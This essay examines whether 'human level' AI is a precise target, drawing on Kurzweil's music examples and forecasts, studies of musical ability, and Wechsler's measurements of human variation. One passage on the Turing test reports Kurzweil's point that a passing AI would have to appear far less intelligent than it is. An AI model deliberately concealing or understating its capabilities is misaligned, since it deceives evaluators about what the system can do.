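# The range of human ability within one domain, with music as the example, and what it means for defining human-level AI

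## Kurzweil's argument that "human level" is a range and not a point

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that performs as well as people do. Forecasters use the term when predicting when machines will be able to do human mental work, and researchers also use it for single skills, such as playing chess or composing music. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to an AI that is competent across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Both terms compare a machine with people, whose abilities differ widely. Some people cannot sing in tune and a few write symphonies, so a machine that composes as well as one person may compose far worse than another.

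The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil raised this difficulty in 2005, using music as his example. This is surprising because he has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, which is one of the best-known forecasts on the subject. In 1965, he had also built a machine that illustrates the problem.

As a high-school student in New York, Kurzweil built a computer and programmed it to find patterns in music by composers such as Mozart and Chopin and then write new pieces in the same style. The project made him a finalist in the 1965 Westinghouse Science Talent Search, a national contest for school students. In *Raymond Kurzweil*, a Scientific American profile published more than four decades later, he says that the pieces lacked the genius of those composers but that a listener could have mistaken them for the work of, perhaps, a student of Chopin's.

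Whether that machine was human-level at composing depends on which people its pieces are compared with. It did very well compared with most adults, who could not write a passable piano piece in anybody's style. It was about level with Chopin's students, if Kurzweil's recollection is fair, though he was judging his own machine and the profile mentions no listening test. It fell short of Chopin, as Kurzweil says himself.

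The *human range* in a skill is the spread of performance from the weakest person to the strongest. The *reference population* is the group we compare the machine with, such as all adults or trained professionals. The *reference point* is the place within that group that counts as human level, such as the middle or the very top. The claim that the 1965 program composed at human level is neither true nor false until someone specifies a reference population and a reference point.

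### Beethoven or the average person

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) points out that people vary greatly within a single skill. When we speak of human levels of composing music, he asks, "do we mean Beethoven, or do we mean the average person?" He makes this point while listing advantages that machines will have over people. Machines can share what they learn directly, while people must pass on knowledge through slow language. Machines also have exact memories, can pool their computing power, and can perform at their peak all the time. They can combine peak skills too, whereas one person may have mastered composition and another transistor design, and nobody has the capacity or the time to reach the top of every specialty.

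Kurzweil doesn't answer this question. In the next sentence he predicts that machines will match and then exceed peak human skill in each area, which makes the question moot, since a machine that outdoes Beethoven also outdoes the average person. He uses the remark to support a claim about how far machines will surpass people. A reader could also draw the more skeptical inference that "human level" is a poor target to forecast, but Kurzweil mostly doesn't pursue it.

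A few paragraphs later, though, Kurzweil's own forecast depends a good deal on which humans the machine is compared with. The forecast concerns "runaway AI", the idea that a machine of human-level intelligence would immediately begin to redesign itself and set off a rapid climb in intelligence. He imagines asking a hundred reasonably well-educated people from a shopping mall to improve on human intelligence. They would not get far, even with the templates of human intelligence in front of them, and would probably have trouble building a simple computer. A hundred scientists and engineers with the right backgrounds could improve the designs they had access to. A machine that only matched the shoppers would not set off the acceleration, but one that matched the engineers and ran much faster eventually would.

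Kurzweil's famous date, around 2029, is when he expected machines to pass the Turing test. He equates passing with the abilities of "an average, educated human", which is the shopping mall sense of human level. He then expected a period of consolidation while machines acquired the remaining skills and knowledge. The enormous expansion of intelligence that he calls the Singularity would come only in the mid-2040s.

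### What the Turing test leaves open

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. Judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people, without seeing any of them, and may ask whatever they like. The machine passes if, after a set time, the judges cannot tell which respondent it is. The people who answer alongside the machine are called foils, and the result depends on who they are. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) notes that Turing did not specify how to administer the test.

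In *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, a piece from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil had already called the Turing test "notably imprecise". He asked how many judges the machine must fool, and how sophisticated the judges and the human foil need to be. If the 1965 program had taken such a test, with listeners in place of interviewers, its output might have passed when mixed with pieces by music students, but probably not when mixed with Chopin's.

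In the 1990 piece, Kurzweil also describes narrower, "domain-specific" Turing tests, in which a computer has to imitate people in one area only. He reported that computer-composed music was having increasing success with listeners, and that chess programs could beat all human players except a small and shrinking number of senior masters. So by 1990 chess programs had passed human level if that means the average player, but not if it means the world champion.

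A page headed Kurzweil Technologies, the name of one of his companies, divides success into four levels. At the lowest level, separate programs arguably pass narrow tests, such as composing music. At the second, it is well established that computers match or exceed human performance across a wide variety of tasks. At the third, a single system arguably passes the full test, but there is controversy over method. At the highest, no reasonable person doubts that computers can pass. The levels are based on how broad the success is and how widely people accept it, and they don't specify how good the music has to be.

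Kurzweil points out in his 2024 book that a machine that could correctly solve any math problem instantly would give itself away, so an AI that passes the Turing test will have to appear far less intelligent than it is in many areas. The test therefore sets a maximum as well as a minimum, and the machine's apparent ability must fall within the human range. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a machine will pass by 2029. Kapor, who bet against it, wrote that the computer would have to communicate "at least as competently as a person", which sets only a minimum and doesn't specify which person.

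### A small experiment in numbers

In his 1990 piece, Kurzweil describes an experiment with the Kurzweil Cybernetic Poet, a program he had written that read poems by human authors, built a model of their word sequences and used it to produce new stanzas. He gave 16 judges 28 stanzas and asked them to identify the computer's. The program had written 16 of the stanzas, and the other 12 were by Shelley, T. S. Eliot, William Carlos Williams and Kurzweil himself. The 13 adults got 63 percent right on average. The three children got 48 percent, about what guessing would give.

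If we treat spotting computer verse as a skill, the adults' scores, which run from 25 to 86 percent, form its *distribution*, meaning the whole set of scores and how often each occurs. The *median*, the score of the middle person when everyone is ranked by score, is 64 percent. The *standard deviation*, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, is about 15 points. A *percentile* is the share of a reference population that a given performance equals or exceeds.

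Suppose a program did the same task and sorted 68 percent of the stanzas correctly. It would be at the 69th percentile among the 13 adults, the 75th if the children were included, and the 50th among the four adults with professional experience of computers. It would also score 18 points below the best adult. Whether the program is human-level at spotting computer verse therefore depends on which people it is compared with, and on whether it has to match the median person or the best one.

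A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A *human baseline* is the measured score of people on those tasks. The 28 stanzas would make a tiny benchmark, and its human baseline could be the adults' average of 63, the best adult's score of 86, or the computer professionals' average of 59.

There are too few scores here to support strong conclusions. A judge who tossed a coin for every stanza would often score nine or ten points above or below 50 percent, so some of the spread is luck. Kurzweil saw no clear trend by experience with poetry or computers. Still, the four computer professionals alone ranged from 25 to 82 percent, so naming a population such as "computer professionals" does not specify a single level of ability.

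### How Kurzweil's own standard moved

Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI has not changed since 1999, but his descriptions of what a machine must do by then have.

Kurzweil's books of 1999 and 2005 used the Turing test as the standard, with an AI whose text nobody could distinguish from a person's. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by a research group that studies AI forecasts, quotes the 2005 prediction of intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans" by the end of the 2020s. That phrase does not specify which humans, although the shopping-mall passage in the same book does. Kurzweil (2003) was no more specific in *The Future of Music in the Age of Spiritual Machines*, a lecture to the Audio Engineering Society. He predicted that human-level AI would come well before 2030 and that machines would far surpass people once they matched "the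 range and subtlety of human intelligence", but he did not say whose music such a machine would be able to write.

Kurzweil raised the question again in 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode. He complained that the language models of the day could work out how many legs ten elephants have but seemed not to understand the same question about eleven. Asked whether all humans would understand that question, he said no, and that this was the key thing: "how advanced a human do you want it to be?" He conceded that the test was not very well defined and proposed making it harder, with a conversation of several hours and a judge who knows what computers can and cannot do. These changes would make the judging stricter, but they don't settle which human should serve as the foil.

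In June 2024, the ambiguity caused a misunderstanding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, read Kurzweil's interview with the journalist Steven Levy in *Wired* as a retreat. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2024), Marcus wrote that Kurzweil had let his date for AGI slip to 2032 and had apparently replaced general intelligence with writing first-rate poetry. Kurzweil emailed him a correction on June 22, which Marcus (2024) published in *clarification from ray kurzweil*. Kurzweil still defined AGI as an AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can", and he still expected it by 2029. He said that matching the best human poets was a higher bar than "mere" AGI and might take longer. Marcus had inferred the three-year delay by applying a remark about the best poets to educated people in general, and he withdrew his reading.

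Kurzweil told Marcus that he had not redefined AGI, and his email ranked the best poets above it. A week later, the *Guardian* published an interview in which he defined the terms differently. He said, as quoted by ZME Science, that an AI is human-level once it can match "the most skilled humans in a particular domain", while AGI has to do whatever any person can do, "but to a superior level". He expected both by 2029, though he said AI might need a few more years to surpass the top humans in a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

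In 2025, Kurzweil again set a high bar, one that no single person has ever met. On a TWiT podcast, he defined AGI as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time", according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. That page is an AI-written summary with human editing, so the quote may not be exact, but it fits the *Guardian* interview much better than the email to Marcus.

Some of this inconsistency is surely loose talk, but Kurzweil can also be read as consistent. He expects that a machine matching an educated person in *every* respect will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, because its abilities will be so uneven and because, as he told Science News, once a computer can do something such as play a board game it goes "way beyond any human". If machines pass through the human range that quickly, they will match an educated person and a top expert at nearly the same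 time, so he can use either as the standard. This reading requires progress to be that fast, and he allows extra years for poets and screenwriters, which shows that even he does not expect it to be that fast everywhere.

### The argument in steps

Kurzweil never set his point out as a formal argument. Put together from the Beethoven question, the shopping mall and the email about poets, it goes like this:

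1. Within a single domain, people's ability varies widely.
2. The phrase "human level" does not say which point in that range it means.
3. The choice of point changes when a machine reaches the target, or whether it reaches it at all.

Therefore "human level" is an imprecise target until somebody names the point.

Evidence can settle whether human ability varies widely. Music is a good domain to examine because psychologists have measured musical ability fairly extensively. "Widely" needs a careful definition, since the same spread can be large by one measure and small by another.

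Kurzweil's own record is the best evidence that "human level" has no default meaning, such as the level of an ordinary adult. He has used the term for decades and has bet money on it, yet he has applied it to the average educated person in one place and to the most skilled people in a domain in another. If there were a default, he of all people would be expected to stick to it.

Kurzweil's argument is about where to draw the line for AGI, and it is compatible with that line being sharp. A commenter on Marcus's post raised a different objection: AGI is a state that you either achieve or you don't, so separating "poetic" AGI from "mere" AGI is no help. But even an all-or-nothing standard needs a threshold. A driving test is pass or fail, and the examiner still has to decide how many mistakes fail it.

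The claim that the choice of point matters is the most open to challenge of the three. It depends on the *crossing time*, the time AI takes to go from beginner level to the level of the best people in one skill. If the crossing took a month, it would not matter whether a forecast meant the average person or Beethoven. If it takes decades, two forecasters can agree on what AI will be able to do and when, yet disagree by decades about when it becomes human-level. Kurzweil's general outlook suggests quick crossings, but his experience with music suggests slow ones. In 1965 he had a program that, by his account, could pass for a student of Chopin's, and forty years later he still used Beethoven as his example of a level that machines had yet to reach. The comparison is rough because the program was a narrow imitator, but it is hard to infer a short crossing time from it.

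Even if all three premises hold, "human level" is ambiguous only for a machine that is better than some people and worse than others. The term is clear at both ends of the range. Whatever reference point is chosen, a program that composes worse than anyone who has ever tried is below human level, and a chess engine that beats the world champion is at or above it.

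## How widely musical ability varies

Kurzweil bases his argument on the premise that people's ability within one domain varies widely. Musical skills include hearing differences in pitch, keeping time, singing in tune, playing instruments, reading music at sight and composing, and someone who is good at one may be poor at another. Nearly every adult can do the first three to some degree, but many have never learned an instrument and most have never composed a piece. Ability is therefore distributed differently from one skill to the next.

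### Hearing differences in pitch

Pitch perception is the easiest of these skills to measure. In a typical test, a listener hears two tones and says whether the second was higher or lower. The test narrows the gap in pitch after correct answers and widens it after mistakes, until it finds the smallest difference the listener can reliably hear. That difference is the listener's *threshold*, and a lower threshold means finer pitch perception. Researchers usually express it in *cents*, which are hundredths of a semitone, the step between neighboring keys on a piano.

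Musicians have much lower thresholds on average. In *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, the average was about 15 cents for musicians and 44 cents for non-musicians. Micheyl, Delhommeau and colleagues (2006), in *Influence of musical and psychoacoustical training on pitch discrimination*, found a larger gap between 30 classical musicians and 30 non-musicians, none of whom had trained for this kind of listening test. The non-musicians' average threshold was more than six times as high as the musicians', and still about four times as high after two hours of training on the task.

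The researchers then had eight new non-musicians practice for 14 hours. After four to eight hours, their thresholds were as low as those of the classical musicians. The musicians hardly improved with training, and their thresholds were already close to those of highly trained listeners in earlier laboratory studies. So classical musicians seem to be near the limit of human hearing on this task, and ordinary adults can catch up with them after a few hours of practice.

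Musicians' and non-musicians' scores also overlap a lot. In *Musicians do not benefit from differences in fundamental frequency*, the musicians' thresholds were better by an average of 1.10 standard deviations. If both groups' scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen non-musician would still have a better threshold than a randomly chosen musician about 22 percent of the time. In *pitch discrimination performance in musicians*, a message to a hearing research mailing list, Micheyl (2007) wrote that people differ substantially both in where they start and in how much they improve.

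People with *congenital amusia*, a lifelong difficulty in perceiving pitch that is better known as tone deafness, are at the bottom of the range. Peretz and Vuvan (2017), in *Prevalence of congenital amusia*, gave 20,000 people three objective tests and a questionnaire and estimated that 1.5 percent have the condition. The usual estimate had been 4 percent, based on a single test in 1980. Amusia runs in families. Peretz and Vuvan found it in 46 percent of amusic people's first-degree relatives (parents, siblings and children). An earlier and much smaller family study, described in *The genetic basis of music ability*, found it in 39 percent of such relatives and in 3 percent of a comparison group. Musical training did not lessen the deficit in Peretz and Vuvan's sample. The eight people who caught up with classical musicians were ordinary non-musicians, and their success does not suggest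 that amusic people could do the same.

Estimates of how common amusia is depend on the score below which researchers call someone amusic, and Henry and McAuley (2010), in *On the Prevalence of Congenital Amusia*, criticized the cut-offs as arbitrary. Hilton, Fiechter and colleagues (2021), in *Am I tone-deaf?*, found no natural break between amusic and other people in data from 700,000 people. Ability followed a continuous bell curve, which suggests that amusic people are at its lower end. On a bell curve, 4 percent of people are more than 1.75 standard deviations below the average, and 1.5 percent are more than 2.17 below it. Moving the cut-off by less than half a standard deviation is therefore enough to change the 1980 estimate of 4 percent to the 2017 estimate of 1.5 percent, although the two studies also used different tests.

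### Following a beat

The best data on rhythm come from *How Musical Are You?*, an online test that the BBC ran in 2011. *The Musicality of Non-Musicians* (Müllensiefen, Gingras and colleagues, 2014) analyzes the results. Volunteers heard short clips of rock, jazz and popular classical music with a track of beeps on top. In half of the clips, the beeps fell exactly on the beat. In the others, they were either out of step with it or 2 percent off in tempo. About 139,000 people judged whether the beeps matched the music. They were right 77 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Guessing would give 50 percent.

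This test measures hearing the beat, which is easier than playing in time. It is also short, with only 15 scored clips, so a person who would get 77 percent right in the long run could easily score ten points higher or lower by luck. When a few dozen people took the test twice, about three weeks apart on average, the correlation between their two results was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People differ in this skill, but somewhat less than the raw scores suggest.

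The BBC volunteers also took a test of memory for melodies, in which they heard two short tunes at different pitch levels and said whether the tunes were otherwise identical. The average score was 75 percent and the standard deviation was 17 points, almost the same as for the beat test, but the high scorers were often different people. The correlation between the two tests was only 0.26. Because the tests are not perfectly reliable, this figure understates the true correlation, but a standard correction raises it only to roughly 0.4, which is still modest. Memory for melody is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how well someone follows a beat, and a person can be at the 90th percentile in one and the 50th in the other.

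### Singing in tune

Most people think they sing worse than they do. In one survey of more than 1,000 university students, about 60 percent said they could not imitate a melody accurately. But *Uncovering phenotypes of poor-pitch singing* (Berkowska and Dalla Bella, 2013) reports that around 85 to 90 percent of untrained singers can sing in tune in laboratory tests. *Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance* reports that around 17 percent of students call themselves tone-deaf, about eleven times the share who have amusia by Peretz and Vuvan's count. Many of these students probably mean that they sing badly.

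Estimates of how many people can sing in tune depend heavily on the definition. *The Prevalence and Correlates of Accurate Singing* (Pfordresher and Demorest, 2021) analyzed results from 632 volunteers who had taken a free online singing test. Each person first sang a familiar song and held a comfortable note so that the program could find a suitable key. They then imitated single notes from a voice and a piano, as well as four-note melodies, for 44 notes in all. A note counted as correct if it was within 50 cents (half a semitone) of the target, since beyond that it is closer to a neighboring note. A singer counted as accurate if at least 90 percent of the notes were correct.

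About half of the online volunteers passed. People who volunteer for a singing test may be unusually good at singing or keen on it, so the researchers added 414 college students who took the test for course credit. In the two samples combined, 37 percent of all participants and 24 percent of those with no musical training were accurate singers. Even among untrained people of similar age, those online hit 78 percent of the notes on average, while those in the laboratory hit only 53 percent.

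Looser rules classify far more of the same singers as accurate. Some earlier researchers averaged each singer's errors, counting sharp notes as positive and flat notes as negative, and called a singer inaccurate only if the average was more than 50 cents off. By that rule, 89 percent of the online volunteers were accurate, and with a limit of 100 cents, 94 percent were. The rule is lenient because sharp and flat errors cancel out, so a singer who is 80 cents sharp on one note and 80 cents flat on the next has an average error of zero. Pfordresher and Demorest's rule is better for judging whether somebody can hold a tune, but neither rule is the natural meaning of "can sing". A claim that a machine sings as well as most people would depend on which rule we used.

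Under the stricter rule, the most common result in both samples was a score between 90 and 100 percent, with a long tail of weaker singers. The median was 94 percent for people who had taken private music lessons and 78 percent for people who had not. In a separate task, raters scored the volunteers' versions of songs such as "Jingle Bells" and "Twinkle, Twinkle Little Star". The median rating was 6 out of 7, meaning the singer stayed in key with some slightly mistuned notes.

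Scores crowd at the top partly because nobody can score above 100 percent and the test leaves out tone, phrasing and expression, which are much of what a professional singer spends years on. An opera soloist and a decent member of a church choir could get the same score. The test can therefore measure how far the weakest singers are below the middle, but not how far the best are above it.

Hearing and singing ability are also only loosely related. People with lower pitch thresholds sang more accurately, but the correlation was only about 0.3. Age, musical training, pitch threshold and self-rated talent together explained just over a quarter of the variation in how well people matched pitch. Of the 58 volunteers who disagreed most strongly with the statement that they were musically talented, 14 percent were nevertheless accurate singers.

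### Skills that many adults never learn

Everyone with normal hearing has had years of exposure to melody and rhythm, but most people who have never had lessons cannot play an instrument at all. In Pfordresher and Demorest's online sample, participants averaged more than five years of musical training, but 46 percent had none, and among the college students the figure was 61 percent. Sight-reading, which is playing a piece from the page without having practiced it, is rarer still because it also requires reading notation fluently. The lower part of the human range in these skills is a large group of people who cannot do them at all, and the median adult may well be among them.

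Absolute pitch is the ability to name a note without hearing another one for reference. In *Revisiting discrete versus continuous models of human behavior*, Van Hedger, Veillette and colleagues (2020) found that people's scores fell into two groups, so a single average would describe hardly anybody. One group did no better than chance. The other ranged from middling to near-perfect performers, with no sharp line between them.

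Researchers have also tried to measure musical ability as a whole. The Goldsmiths Musical Sophistication Index, which Müllensiefen and colleagues developed with the BBC data, is a questionnaire about musical habits, training and skills that gives a general score from 18 to 126. The 147,633 people in their sample had an average score of 81.6, with a standard deviation of 20.6. The spread is large, but these people had volunteered for a test called *How Musical Are You?*, so people with little interest in music were probably rare. In *Acquisition of musical skills and abilities in older adults*, two groups of older people with little musical training averaged about 53, which would be roughly the 8th percentile of the BBC volunteers if their scores followed a bell curve.

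Self-ratings are also hard to compare between groups. *Neural Advantages of Older Musicians Involve the Cerebellum* includes scores for 30 older musicians who filled in a Japanese translation of the questionnaire. They rated their perceptual abilities, such as telling when someone is out of tune, at 47.5 out of 63 on average. The BBC volunteers, of whom only 1.8 percent gave music as their occupation, averaged 50.2. The musicians probably rated themselves lower because people judge themselves against those around them, and musicians spend their time with other musicians. In the BBC data, the general score correlated with the beat test at 0.38 and the melody test at 0.29, so it does track real ability, but loosely.

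### How much practice explains

Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, gave the best-known account of why some musicians become so much better than others. They argued that the differences are closely related to *deliberate practice*, effortful activities designed to improve performance, usually begun in childhood. For example, they found that the more accomplished groups of violin students at a music academy in West Berlin had accumulated more practice. They argued that innate ability plays no important role, except for height and body size in some sports.

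Macnamara and Maitra repeated the violin study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019) and did not find that accumulated practice rose with each level of skill. They concluded that practice still had a substantial effect, but a considerably smaller one than in the original study. According to Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019), practice explained 26 percent of the variance in the violinists' performance, compared with 48 percent in 1993. Practice that a teacher had designed did not explain more than practice alone, which fits poorly with a theory that emphasizes how well practice is designed.

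These percentages can make the spread that would remain if everyone practiced equally look smaller than it is, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. If practice explains 26 percent of the variance, violinists with the same hours of practice would still show about 86 percent of the original spread in skill. With the 1993 figure of 48 percent, they would show 72 percent, so on either estimate two violinists who have practiced equally can differ greatly in skill.

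Both studies compared violinists who had all practiced a great deal, so the results don't show that practice matters little. Among adults in general, many of whom have never touched a violin, practice must explain far more of the difference in who can play one. The gap between an ordinary adult and a conservatory violinist is mostly a matter of practice, in the sense that nobody reaches that level without it. Practice explains much less of the difference among conservatory violinists.

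### What twin studies add

Researchers use twin studies to estimate the *heritability* of a skill or habit, which is the share of its variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences between people. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. In the simplest method, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores had a correlation of 0.60 and fraternal twins' scores 0.35, heritability would be 50 percent. The figure applies to the population and test studied, and it does not measure how much of any one person's skill is inborn.

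Miriam Mosing, Fredrik Ullén and colleagues gave a test of musical ability to more than 10,000 Swedish twins and asked how much they had practiced. The amount of practice was itself 40 to 70 percent heritable. If practice improved scores on such tests, the identical twin who had practiced more should score higher than the other. But *Auditory affective processing, musicality, and the development of misophonic reactions*, which summarizes this research, reports that identical twins who differ in practice have similar musical ability.

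Starting lessons early seems to matter less than many parents hope. People who began young tend to be more musical as adults, but in *Why Is an Early Start of Training Related to Musical Skills*, identical twins who had started earlier did no better on tests of musical aptitude than their twins who had started later. Their starting ages differed by only about a year and a half on average, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of starting at five rather than fifteen.

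Ericsson did not accept that these results apply to experts. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), he and Kyle Harwell pointed out that the Swedish researchers had themselves said another measure, such as success in the musical world, might have given different results. Very few of the twins were professional musicians. Ericsson and Harwell also reanalyzed an older study of high-school twins, in which musical achievement had appeared heritable. When they raised the threshold for achievement to the level of the West Berlin students, the genetic effect was no longer statistically significant.

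The first objection is a good one, because the Swedish test measured listening, which is a different skill from playing the violin. The reanalysis is weaker evidence. Few people in any ordinary sample reach the standard of a music academy, so even a large genetic effect could fail to reach statistical significance. The twin results make it hard to argue that differences in musical listening come mainly from practice, but the origin of differences among professionals is much less certain.

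If enough practice lets people bypass their genetic starting point, genetic effects on performance should shrink as practice accumulates. In *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory*, Mosing, Verweij and colleagues (2024) treat this prediction as central to the theory. *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition* reports evidence against this prediction, using polygenic scores that add up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with cognitive ability. The gap in musical achievement between people with high and low scores was wider among those who had practiced a lot. One of the interactions between practice and polygenic score lost significance when the researchers looked only at musically active people, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds up, giving everybody more lessons would raise the average and also widen the range.

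These results are compatible with the finding that non-musicians can match classical musicians' pitch thresholds within eight hours, because those eight people drilled the exact task the researchers measured. The twins mostly practiced instruments, and years at the piano may do little to improve scores on a listening test that is unlike anything a pianist does. This is a reason to be cautious about any measured gap between people, since a large gap can close quickly with the right training and a small one can be very hard to close.

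### Composing

The range of ability is hardest to measure in composing, which was Kurzweil's own example. Most adults have never written a piece of music, so there is nothing to grade. Giving them all a zero would be a guess, because some might write a pleasant tune if asked. There is also no right answer to mark a composition against. Pitch accuracy can be marked by checking whether a note is within 50 cents of its target, but whether one song is better than another depends on who is listening.

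General tests of musicality don't measure how much ability varies at the upper end. Müllensiefen and colleagues wanted their index to cover composers, producers and DJs as well as performers, but they designed it for the general population and did not try to distinguish between professionals. The maximum score is 126, only about 2.2 standard deviations above the average of the BBC volunteers. A keen amateur who chose the top answer to every question would reach that maximum, the same score as the highest Beethoven could have received.

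The other approach is to look at how often people still play each composer's work. A few composers, such as Bach, Mozart and Beethoven, fill a large part of classical concert programs, and orchestras almost never play most of the others who wrote for them. This is good evidence that listeners and performers value a few composers far above the rest.

How often orchestras perform a composer's work is poor evidence of how much better that composer was than others. An evening's program has room for only three or four pieces. If every orchestra had the same tastes and always chose its favorites, composers who were slightly better than their rivals would get all of the performances. Fame widens the gap, because audiences buy tickets for names they know and musicians learn the pieces their teachers learned. A composer with a hundred times as many performances as another may not be even twice as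 good, and it is unclear what "twice as good" would mean. Whether the range of ability counts as wide depends on the scale used to measure it, which is a problem for other skills as well.

Even without a scale for measuring ability, nearly everyone who knows the repertoire would put Beethoven above a competent student of composition, and the student above an adult who has never written any music.

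### Three musical targets

Suppose three researchers each try to build a machine with human-level musical ability. One aims to match the median adult, another the median conservatory graduate, and the third the best living composer. Their targets differ more for some musical skills than for others.

In both pitch discrimination and singing accuracy, most of the measurable range is below the level of the music graduate. The smallest pitch difference the median adult can hear is perhaps three to six times larger than the smallest the graduate can hear. The graduate is already near the limit of human hearing, so the best composer can hardly be much better, and may be worse, since great composing doesn't depend on hearing differences of a few cents. In singing, people without lessons typically hit about three-quarters of the notes, while people with lessons hit more than nine in ten, which leaves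 little room for improvement.

The median adult cannot play the violin at all, while a violin graduate has practised for years and may still be clearly better or worse than other graduates with the same hours of practice. A performance graduate may have composed almost nothing beyond a few harmony exercises, and so may be closer in composing ability to the median adult than to the best living composer. A machine that matched the median graduate in every musical skill might never write a piece that anyone wanted to hear again, even though it would hear pitch about as well as any human can.

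## Whether the human range is wide or narrow depends on the scale

Beethoven composed better than the average person, but how much better depends on what is counted. Two people can be close together on one scale and very far apart on another, even when everyone agrees on the facts about them. Kurzweil's premise that ability varies widely within a domain is therefore incomplete without a scale, much as "human level" is incomplete without a reference point.

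### Scales with a zero and scales without one

Length, weight and speed are measured on *ratio scales*, on which zero means none at all. If one person runs twice as fast as another, that is true in both miles and kilometers per hour. Celsius is not a ratio scale, because its zero is the point at which water freezes. If two healthy people have temperatures of 36.3 and 37.7 degrees Celsius, the higher figure is 4 percent larger than the lower one. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the difference is less than half a percent.

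Most mental tests, like the Celsius scale, have an arbitrary zero, so the ratio between two scores is meaningless. Test designers adjust IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Someone three standard deviations above the average has an IQ of 145 and someone three below has 55, a ratio of 2.6. If the designers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would have scores of 800 and 200, a ratio of 4.

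Percentiles avoid this problem because they only rank people, but for the same reason they can't show whether a range is wide. The best of a thousand people is at the 100th percentile whether she is slightly better than the second best or far better. People fill the whole percentile scale for body temperature, which varies little, just as they do for composing ability. So a percentile can serve as a reference point, but it can't show how far apart two reference points are.

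Even when a scale has a real zero, we can often choose what to count, and that choice can change how large a gap looks. In Pfordresher and Demorest's singing test, the median singer with private lessons hit 94 percent of the notes and the median singer without them hit 78 percent. The ratio between the two is 1.2 if we count the notes they hit and 3.7 if we count the notes they missed.

### Wechsler's small ratios

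The American psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, tried to measure the human range by searching the published literature for measurements of people. He concluded in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) that people differ much less than most of us believe. The common impression he started from was that the gap between an Einstein or a Shakespeare and ordinary people is nearly limitless.

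For each trait, Wechsler compared the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand and divided the larger value by the smaller. He left out the first and last to remove freak cases and errors. He preferred this ratio to the standard deviation because very little of his data followed a bell curve. The British psychologist William Stephenson listed some of the roughly ninety results in a review of the book (Stephenson, 1936, *The Range of Human Capacities*).

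| Trait or task | Ratio of the extremes |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height (American soldiers) | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Carbon dioxide breathed out per minute | 1.54 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

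The ratios are small, and they tend to rise as the task gets more complex. But several of the smallest are for things the body has to keep within narrow limits. Someone with twice the usual amount of calcium in the blood would be dangerously ill, so the ratio of 1.26 for calcium doesn't tell us how much people differ at the violin.

The units also matter. If everybody had the same build, weight would rise with the cube of height, so a ratio of 1.28 in height would become 2.1 in weight. The same people would look much more varied in weight than in height.

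The ratios also depend on who is in the sample. The height figure comes from more than 96,000 soldiers, a group that excludes children and most people with serious growth disorders. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts the full range of human height at a factor of about four and the common range at about 1.5.

Stephenson admired the book but thought Wechsler could have found very different numbers if he had looked further. His example was an intelligence test for students entering University College London, on which the 2nd and 999th person in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. With a more varied group, he wrote, the ratio could reach the hundreds. Next to a person who got one answer right, someone who scored 400 would look 400 times as able. In Stephenson's view, everything depended on what one counted as the "units of amount".

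He added that a longer exam with more questions would widen the gap between the brilliant and the slow. The difference in their marks would grow, but the ratio between them would stay the same if everyone kept working at the same pace.

Musical skills do not fit Wechsler's pattern well. In Micheyl and colleagues' study, the non-musicians' average pitch threshold was more than six times the musicians' average. That ratio is bigger than any in the table, even though it compares group averages rather than extremes. For composing, the ratio is undefined because most adults have composed nothing, so we would have to divide by zero.

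Wechsler thought of a capacity as something like a volume, such as the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, published by Genetics and Human Agency, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees with applying this idea to intelligence. Lung capacity can be measured in liters, but it is hard to say what the equivalent unit would be for musical ability.

### Why output is more unequal than ability

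People's output at work often varies by far more than Wechsler's ratios. According to AI Impacts, the physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the largest group. Some people also put the gap between good and bad programmers at a factor of ten, though others dispute this. In one year of the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

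A student can score zero on the Putnam and still have some mathematical ability. On an easier paper, the bottom third would have had different scores, and the best students would have clustered near full marks, as good singers did on the online singing test. An examiner can make the same group of people look similar or very unequal by changing how hard the questions are.

Modest differences in ability can produce even Shockley's tenfold gap. Suppose publishing research requires six things, such as finding a good problem, solving it and writing up the answer, and a scientist's output is the product of how well they do each one. A scientist who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at all six will produce about eleven times as much, because 1.5 to the sixth power is about 11.4. This explanation works best if the six abilities tend to go together, because few people would be ahead in all of them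 if they were unrelated.

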